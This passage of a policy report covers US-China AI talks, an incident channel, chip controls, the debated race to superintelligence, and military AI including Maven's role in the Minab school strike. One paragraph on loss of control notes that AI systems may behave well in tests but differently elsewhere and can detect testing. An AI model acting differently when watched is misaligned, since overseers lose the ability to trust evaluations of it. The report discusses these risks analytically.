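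The 1963 agreement did not need to define an emergency either, since the leaders could use the hotline whenever they judged it necessary. A promise to report accidents is more demanding, and the two superpowers made one only in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The AI channel is meant to combine a hotline with a promise to report incidents from the beginning. The earlier agreements covered nuclear weapons controlled by armed forces, but the AI channel also has to deal with private companies, which may know about an incident long before their governments do.

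China's record with hotlines is a bigger worry than the missing definitions. Beijing did not answer calls on its hotline with Washington after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues in protest. Refusing to answer is an easy way for a government to show anger, and an AI channel would fail in the same way if Beijing treated it as a favour to Washington.

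### Safety talks run by trade negotiators

The AI talks grew out of the trade talks, and Bessent remains in charge of both. One clear advantage over Geneva is that Bessent and He Lifeng can take an idea to their presidents and get an answer within days, as they did with the incident channel. But the Treasury has little experience with AI, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate the many agencies that want to take part in the talks.

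OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI test their models, but CAISI cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the agency to pause publication of its evaluations. China has several agencies that deal with AI, but none has clear responsibility for judging the risks of frontier models. An agreement between Bessent and He would therefore depend on people in both capitals who rarely have both an understanding of the models and authority over them.

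Asia Society suggests that the talks begin with AI's potential to help people make biological or nuclear weapons. Neither government wants other countries or terrorists to gain that ability. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. Cyberattacks are a harder subject because Washington accuses China of carrying them out. Even so, Nikkei reported that the Americans planned to raise them in September and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

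Greer said in September that export controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the AI discussions, although relaxing them is what Beijing has most consistently wanted. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping any talks on export controls separate from exchanges on AI safety, which it argues should not be a negotiation in which each side gives something up.

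Whether the United States should link chip exports to AI risk talks depends on what it wants from China. Suppose an incident channel is worth 3 to each country. Both should accept it without any further concession. If the United States starts offering chips for it, China learns that it can hold out for more, and the channel may never open. Now suppose the United States wants American experts to examine Chinese frontier models, which would be a gain of 6 for the United States and a loss of 4 for China. China will refuse unless it gets something else worth more than 4. Permission to buy better chips might then make a deal possible, as long as the United States would lose less than 6 by granting it.

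So far the talks have dealt with modest measures, so keeping chips off the agenda makes sense. More ambitious agreements will probably have to include chips, both because chip sales can be offered in return for concessions and because limits on AI development are hard to check without knowing where the chips are. But selling chips in exchange for safety inspections would strengthen the laboratories that the inspections were meant to restrain.

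The AI talks are also less separate from trade in practice than on paper. The same few people negotiate over AI, tariffs and rare earths, often in the same week, and the two countries' trade truce is temporary. If trade relations collapse, the AI talks could easily stop too, just when a misunderstood incident would be most dangerous. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI accidents about equally, since neither would then gain by withholding cooperation.

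Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department moved to restrict rented computing power, AsiaOne reported. Xi still gave a speech calling for closer coordination on AI safety, which suggests Beijing sees some value in the talks for their own sake. But a speech is easy to give, and a stronger test would be whether China sends experts to the next session after Washington has done something Beijing dislikes.

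### Wider forums

An AI accident in either country could harm other countries, whose governments have no part in these talks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, August 2026) described the United Nations' forum on AI as making progress and company leaders as taking a larger part in international meetings. Both developments continued in November.

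On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call has one advantage over the US-China channel for reporting incidents, because some of its signatories are the companies that would discover an accident first. However, their alerts would not necessarily reach China.

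Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The United States and China both belong to the UN, so neither would start outside such a framework, but Guterres cannot require them to accept one. Accepting independent oversight would also commit both countries to far more than they have been willing to promise each other.

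## The claimed race to superintelligence between the United States and China

In September 2026, President Trump approved a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, but as Rendall and colleagues note, he has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Many American officials and executives describe AI as a race to superintelligence that will leave one of the two countries dominant. Several American companies are trying to build superintelligence first, but there is much less evidence that the Chinese government is. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, however, and Beijing could change its plans quickly.

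### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), that superintelligence would work like billions of tireless scientists and engineers and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

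If AI makes military technology advance ten times as fast, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which is the gap between the US-led coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner thinks this lead would be enough to overcome even nuclear weapons, because the leader could find its rival's submarines and build thousands of missile interceptors. If AI also began to improve itself very quickly, a lead of "mere months" might be decisive, since AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time.

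He also argues that a lead is good for safety. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to make sure it can control its systems and still be ahead, while a country two months ahead cannot. He expects any treaty to fail while the race is close, because either side could secretly restart development and win. Once it was clear the United States would win, he would have it offer China a deal in which Washington would leave the Chinese government alone and share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

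That offer would come when China had its strongest reason to attack American data centres, just before the United States pulled too far ahead to catch. Aschenbrenner himself expects a great temptation to strike first. China would also have little reason to trust a promise of non-interference from a country about to become able to overthrow its government, which is an extreme case of the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that the plan relies on Washington to use its lead to improve safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest.

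In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal to Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Executive Summary* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most researchers mean by superintelligence. It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

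The comparison with the Manhattan Project is apt in a way the Commission probably did not intend, because the project's scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first even though the German army had given up on building one in 1942. The Allies learned this in late 1944 but continued the project.

A year later, the Commission's top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", but it also let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced either. If Washington expected a lead of a few months to decide the future of the world, it would probably not let its rival buy hundreds of thousands of chips in exchange for a 25%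 tariff.

### What China seems to want

In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, rejects the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. He concludes, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that the two countries compete over AI.

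Later that year, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods were probably not enough to reach it. They also wrote that the country's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that nobody had found signs of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government was focusing on the AI+ Initiative, which aims to get AI into factories, hospitals, schools and offices and so help the economy move away from low-cost exports. The State Council's August 2025 plan sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets without building a frontier model.

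Americans who believe in the race often cite a 2017 plan in which China said it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the plan's target for the AI industry was 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion in today's money. One market forecast puts the American AI industry at $224 billion in 2030. A government that expected AGI by then would have set a far higher target, since some forecasters think AGI could more than double output per person every year. But the plan predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want now.

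China's handling of American chips in 2026 is better evidence, because China gave up computing power it needed. Regulators rationed imports of the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, an industry that will take years to mature. On 3 December two members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued that China's chip factories still could not meet domestic demand. A government trying to reach superintelligence as soon as possible would have taken every chip it could get. This does not rule out a longer race, in which waiting for domestic chips would make sense.

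Some Chinese companies have bigger ambitions than their government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, but Amazon alone planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025, most of it for AI. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, which would make little sense in a race for a decisive weapon.

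A secret government project is possible, and public documents could not reveal it. But it would need an enormous number of chips in a country where companies pay triple the usual price for them, and somebody would probably notice. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

### Could China change its mind?

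In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI once AI began to automate programming and earn huge revenues, so his argument did not depend on China already racing. He thought China would then build power stations and data centres faster than the United States could. He notes that China had added roughly as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the whole American grid had.

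Several of those alarms have since gone off, and AI now does much of the programming at leading laboratories. Xi's public response has been to warn about loss of control, call for open-source models and promise to share AI with poorer countries. Beijing may still be slow to react, or may be reacting in private. The Politburo could adopt a new goal quickly, but it would then need months to take over companies' chips and staff and years to make enough chips of its own. The United States would therefore probably have some warning, though perhaps not much if a few months were decisive.

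American policy could change China's mind. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, challenges the idea of a contest that only one of two superpowers can win. Its contributors warn that talk of an arms race could bring one about, whether or not it is accurate now, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

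American technology companies have done much to spread the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they promote it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. Companies have also cited China when asking for more power stations, access to copyrighted data and an end to state-level AI laws. Their interest in the claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. The rationing of chips and the absence of a national target are stronger evidence on whether it is true.

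### Does it matter who gets there first?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson argue that the United States is not in a race with China, and that such a race would not be worth running. Economic history provides one reason to agree. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from spreading a major technology through its whole economy than from inventing it. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemistry and many of the era's great inventions came from Europe, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this to the large number of ordinary mechanical engineers the country trained, who brought machine tools and new production methods into one industry after another.

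By this argument, the advantage in AI goes to the country whose hospitals, small firms and government offices learn to use good models, even if another country has the best one. Ding has also argued that observers overrate China because they look at its research and overlook its slow adoption of new technology. The AI+ Initiative could be an attempt to fix this weakness. If Ding is right, China has made the more useful choice by competing on adoption, and an American crash programme for AGI would leave the United States less prepared to do the same.

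Ding's cases all involve technologies that people took decades to learn to use. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would skip much of that process, because it could design factories and run the robots that build them, with few human engineers. A weapon can also be decisive without spreading through an economy. The disagreement is therefore about whether advanced AI will remain a tool that organisations adopt slowly. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who expect procurement and production to delay even brilliant ideas. Until AI can do that work too, Ding's history seems the better guide.

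### How big is the lead, and can it last?

Most estimates put Chinese models a few months behind American ones. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) includes several. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, put the gap at three to six months. In 2026 the Commerce Department put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In August Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said China was already winning in open models, whose weights are published, and might start to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or 2027. These assessments do not show a trend because the three sources were measuring different things. Delangue's company also benefits when open models do well.

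An eight-month gap is small even by the standards used to argue for racing. If AI made military technology advance ten times as fast, eight months would be equal to less than seven years of ordinary progress. To produce the 20-year lead at the lower end of Aschenbrenner's Gulf War range, AI would have to speed up progress thirtyfold, or eightyfold if the gap were three months. The real gap may be wider than the published one because American laboratories keep some of their strongest models to themselves.

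Chips may give the United States a more lasting advantage than models do. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies is stronger, and Aschenbrenner's billions of automated scientists would all need chips to run on. The new American rule on rented compute could add to this advantage. The Business Times reported in November 2026 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*) that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to foreign data centres.

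The lead in models is harder to protect, partly because of *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to get good answers, and it doesn't require stealing the weights, because any company that sells access to its best model also sells the outputs needed for distillation.

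In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them. According to AsiaOne, the officials said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Chinese embassy in Washington had called a similar accusation in April "baseless". But Reuters reported that November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Chinese officials had defended the technique, called distillation, as standard during talks in July. Developers everywhere use distillation, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors.

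It is uncertain how much distillation has helped narrow the gap between American and Chinese models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, distillation may be better for catching up than for overtaking, since a company that learns mostly from American models needs those models to be better than its own. American companies could protect their lead by keeping their best models off the market, but they would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones.

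### The three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers: defeat in the race, war, and the loss of human control over AI.

The United States could lose the race, a danger that is easy to overlook while it is ahead. At most one side can win, and the American lead is only months. If losing means permanent subjection, as the case for racing assumes, it is reckless to provoke a rival that has a larger electricity supply and has not yet started racing. Supporters of racing can answer that China will start anyway, so the argument depends heavily on how much American behaviour affects Chinese plans.

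A race could lead to war because governments in a hurry would automate more of their armed forces and leave commanders less time to think in a crisis. Some might give AI a part in launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, called the "dead hand", and a weaker state losing ground might want one too. Secret cyberattacks add to the danger because a government could enter a confrontation confident of its strength, unaware that its rival had already broken into its systems.

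Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack just to stop a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and proof that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might frighten a government as much. Governments that don't take superintelligence seriously are less likely to go to war over it, but they are also careless about losing control of it.

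Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build AI carries the danger of losing control of the systems themselves. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but a reward depends on what a system does and doesn't reveal why. A system that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere, and recent models can often detect when they are being tested. Finding and fixing such problems takes time and cooperation between rivals, and a race makes both harder to get. The least careful developer may set the level of risk for everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people said "better dead than red" during the Cold War.

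*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists experts' widely differing estimates of the chance that humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it at zero, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has studied the danger for decades, above 95%. Someone who agrees with LeCun would count only the dangers of defeat and war against racing. If the chance were even 5%, a tenth of Hinton's estimate, a race would be worth running only if it prevented something very bad.

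Supporters of racing reply that if the United States slowed down alone, a less careful country might build superintelligence instead. Rendall and colleagues propose that the United States share what it learns about safety, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

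### The missile gap

A mistaken belief about a rival has started an American build-up before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960, and perhaps 500 a year or two later. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, which he could not publish. John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead, known as the "missile gap", an issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

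By September 1961, satellite photographs had persuaded the analysts to lower their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The actual number was about four, and the missile gap was heavily in America's favour.

Americans had armed against a Soviet force that did not exist, and the correction did not stop the build-up. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union kept building until, around 1970, it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In a 1967 speech, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviet Union was planning, and said that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

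Something similar could happen with AI if American efforts to win persuaded Beijing that it had to race. American chip controls have already given China a reason to develop its own chips faster. But the comparison fails in several ways. Photographs could settle the missile gap because it was a mistake about the number of missiles. Chinese models really are close behind, so any mistake about China would concern its aims, which photographs can't show. Khrushchev also encouraged the error by boasting, whereas China's leaders mostly talk about using AI in the economy and keeping it under human control.

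The largest difference from the missile race is that the US government could have stopped buying Minuteman missiles at 200, whereas companies set the pace of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that the real race to AGI is between American companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still compete with one another if the government concluded that China was not racing.

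## Military AI: the Iran war and the talks on autonomous weapons

Armed forces are in an AI arms race in the older, military sense, because each wants to use AI to find and destroy the other's weapons first. The United States has used AI this way on a large scale in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American missiles also hit a primary school on the first day. Governments have discussed limits on military AI for more than a decade, but mostly for weapons that attack without human approval, whereas in the Iran war officers are supposed to approve every target.

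### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir, helps officers decide what to attack and how. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the current version, drawing on a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Officers can ask for a list of one type of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. Maven then suggests which unit should attack each target, from what direction and with what weapon. After a strike, it reviews the damage reports and produces a new list, all within minutes.

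Since late 2024, Maven has also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Klare says the combined system can generate target lists, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up the lists. Both accounts could be right if Claude summarises documents and other parts of Maven build the lists.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former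 State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for military victory.

### The Minab school

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh in the southern town of Minab, taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, identified by name at least 157 people killed there. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same totals and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so most of what is known about the cause comes from leaks.

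The leaks largely agree on where the error began. The building was once part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and satellite images show that it got separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. But the analyst recorded them in a program not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, then used the outdated record to set the coordinates. Senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to CNN's sources, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before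 deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike on a school in Iran. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from an ordinary human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued that AI would have been less likely to make that error, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the strike with earlier American mistakes in Afghanistan, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people.

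In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had played a larger part in the Minab strike, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day, some officers trusted its recommendations too much, and no specialist in preventing civilian harm assessed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Some officers had expected Maven to detect out-of-date intelligence, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's retelling of Bloomberg's report. Palantir has since added a feature to detect it.

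These accounts are mostly compatible. The database was wrong before Maven used it, and a slower campaign would have started from the same record. But speed makes such errors harder to catch, because people now have minutes rather than hours to check a list. Longer lists also contain more errors. If one record in 500 is out of date, a list of 1,000 targets contains two mistakes and a list of 13,000 contains 26. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions are a common cause of civilian deaths, and that AI which merely copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

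David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision to strike. If so, the attack met the standard of human involvement that Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen. But human approval protects civilians only if the person has enough time and information to reject a strike.

### How speed can feed a race

Cooper said in March that AI helped American leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". An enemy with the means would want to speed up its own decisions too.

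Suppose country A needs six hours to find and hit one of country B's mobile missile launchers, and B's officers need two hours to decide whether to move it, fire it or wait. They can decide before A strikes. If A cuts its time to one hour, B may lose the launcher before its officers have decided. B could let software make the decision in ten minutes, but A would then face missiles that might be launched at ten minutes' notice, which would give A a reason to automate its own response. Neither side would be safer, and both would have lost the time in which an officer might have spotted a false alarm.

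B can instead hide its launchers, defend them or put missiles on submarines, which are much harder to find. A state whose weapons can survive an attack has less need to hurry, so the pressure to automate is greatest for weapons that an enemy can easily find.

The Iran war shows only the first half of this process, since Iran could not match American targeting. Other governments may respond by automating faster, but it is too early to say how far they have done so. As Rendall and colleagues point out, even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

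### Could AI steady a crisis?

People also make terrible decisions under pressure. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack. A system that flagged the error might have saved the passengers.

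Some scholars cited by Rendall and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. AI might be less affected than people by emotion and common errors of judgement, and could help monitor arms control agreements. Better surveillance could also reassure a government that no attack was coming, and good automated defences could let it wait to see whether a warning was real. More accurate weapons might kill fewer civilians. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but fewer fatal ones overall than human drivers.

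The political scientist Kenneth Payne doubts that AI understands context and meaning well enough. He argues that in the Cuban missile crisis, a program designed to assume that opponents act rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy can also deceive an AI system. The comparison with self-driving cars leaves out that AI also increases the number of strikes, as Albergotti partly acknowledges. If AI halved the error rate but led to ten times as many strikes, there would be five times as many errors.

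AI is therefore most likely to steady a crisis when it gives leaders better warning or more time, and least likely to when it helps them attack sooner, but the same system can do both.

### Why military software is hard to limit

A system that combines radar and satellite data to find an enemy's missile launchers can also track incoming missiles. NATO, whose stated purpose is defence, bought a version of Maven in 2025. An outsider who saw Maven running at a headquarters could not tell whether its owner meant to use it for attack or defence, so even a defensive purchase can add to the security dilemma.

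Software is also harder to count than missiles, because an army can install a targeting program on another thousand computers in an afternoon. A drone that needs an operator's permission to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove that requirement after an inspector has left.

Even a military may not know what its own software did. In a separate investigation, Airwars asked about a death in the American strikes on Iraq and Syria of February 2024, which hit more than 85 targets. A military spokesperson replied that the armed forces could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. That answer is convenient for the military because it makes blame harder to assign. If it is true, foreign inspectors could not find out either, unless armies first agreed to record what their systems recommended and who approved it. Such records would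 be useful after a strike like Minab, but governments would hesitate to share them because they would also reveal a great deal about how their armies fight.

### American and Chinese programmes

Both governments have said publicly that they want more AI in their armed forces, and each has cited the other as a reason.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated aim** | An "AI-first" military, in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's words (2026) | Faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", in Xi's report to the 2022 party congress |
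| **View of the rival** | The Replicator drone programme (2023) was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers | The 2019 defence white paper accuses Washington of seeking "absolute military superiority" |
| **Published budget** | $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in the 2026 financial year | No separate figure; the whole official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan ($250 billion) |
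| **Human control** | Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Position papers call for human control of weapons, without a comparable published directive |

The American and Chinese budgets are not comparable, because the American figure includes drones and ships as well as the software that guides them, and China does not disclose what it spends on military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on it, but that estimate is old and uses a narrower definition than the American figure.

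Replicator is close to a textbook example of an arms race, because the Pentagon announced it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years and fell well short. Still, neither country would abandon military AI if the other did, because every large army has seen drones transform the war in Ukraine.

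### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy directing the Pentagon to accept the risks of imperfect AI, arguing that moving too slowly was riskier. He also called for new AI contracts to permit any lawful use. Anthropic was willing to supply Claude for most military purposes but, Airwars notes, refused to remove safeguards against using it for surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. The company was mainly worried about mass surveillance of Americans, and it argued that current models were not reliable enough to kill without human oversight.

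Pentagon officials said that they did not plan to use Claude in either way, but that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces could lawfully do. On 27 February, the day before the war began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic went to court. The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately, so American forces went on using it in Iran while officials recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over.

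Rivalry with China probably made Hegseth less willing to accept the restrictions, since his strategy treated delay as the greater danger. Competition between American companies made it easier to refuse them, because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. But OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If its terms hold up in practice, the Pentagon accepted similar limits from a company that gave it more say over how to apply them. The dispute was therefore at least partly about who had the authority to set limits, which would have been a problem even without a foreign rival.

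The episode also shows that a supplier may learn little about how its product is used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web.

### The UN talks

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They set up a group of experts, which first met in 2017. The group's draft text defines an autonomous weapon roughly as one that can select and attack a target without a human operator intervening. The draft would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war and regulate the rest.

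Maven is not an autonomous weapon by this definition, because officers decide whether to act on its recommendations. A treaty based on the draft would probably not have covered the Minab strike, but the existing laws of war do. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which those laws require.

The group works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement, and after more than a decade there is no treaty. Under its latest mandate, it is meant to finish in time for a review conference in November 2026. Frustrated governments have also taken the issue to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, though they are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution that expressed concern about autonomous weapons and requested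 a report from the secretary-general. The United States voted in favour and Russia against. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a new resolution on the subject by 156 votes to 5. This time the United States voted against it, as did Russia.

American officials have long argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient and that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Among other criteria, the weapon must be impossible to stop once activated and able to learn and expand its abilities in ways people did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept a ban on these terms and keep nearly everything it is likely to build.

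### The REAIM declarations

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The summits' declarations apply to systems like Maven as well as to autonomous weapons, but they are voluntary.

| Summit | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague, February 2023** | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| **Seoul, September 2024** | 61 countries | Yes | No |
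| **A Coruña, February 2026** | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |

Support fell as the texts became more specific. The first called generally for responsible use, while the third affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and the sharing of information about national oversight. Tension between Washington and its European allies also made some governments hesitate.

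At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. This describes limits on speed well, since an army that pauses to check its targets may lose to one that doesn't. It applies less well to testing and accurate records. An army that destroys a school because its database is ten years out of date gains no military advantage, so it would have reason to fix the database even if its rivals did not fix theirs.

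## Models and an experiment on racing and safety

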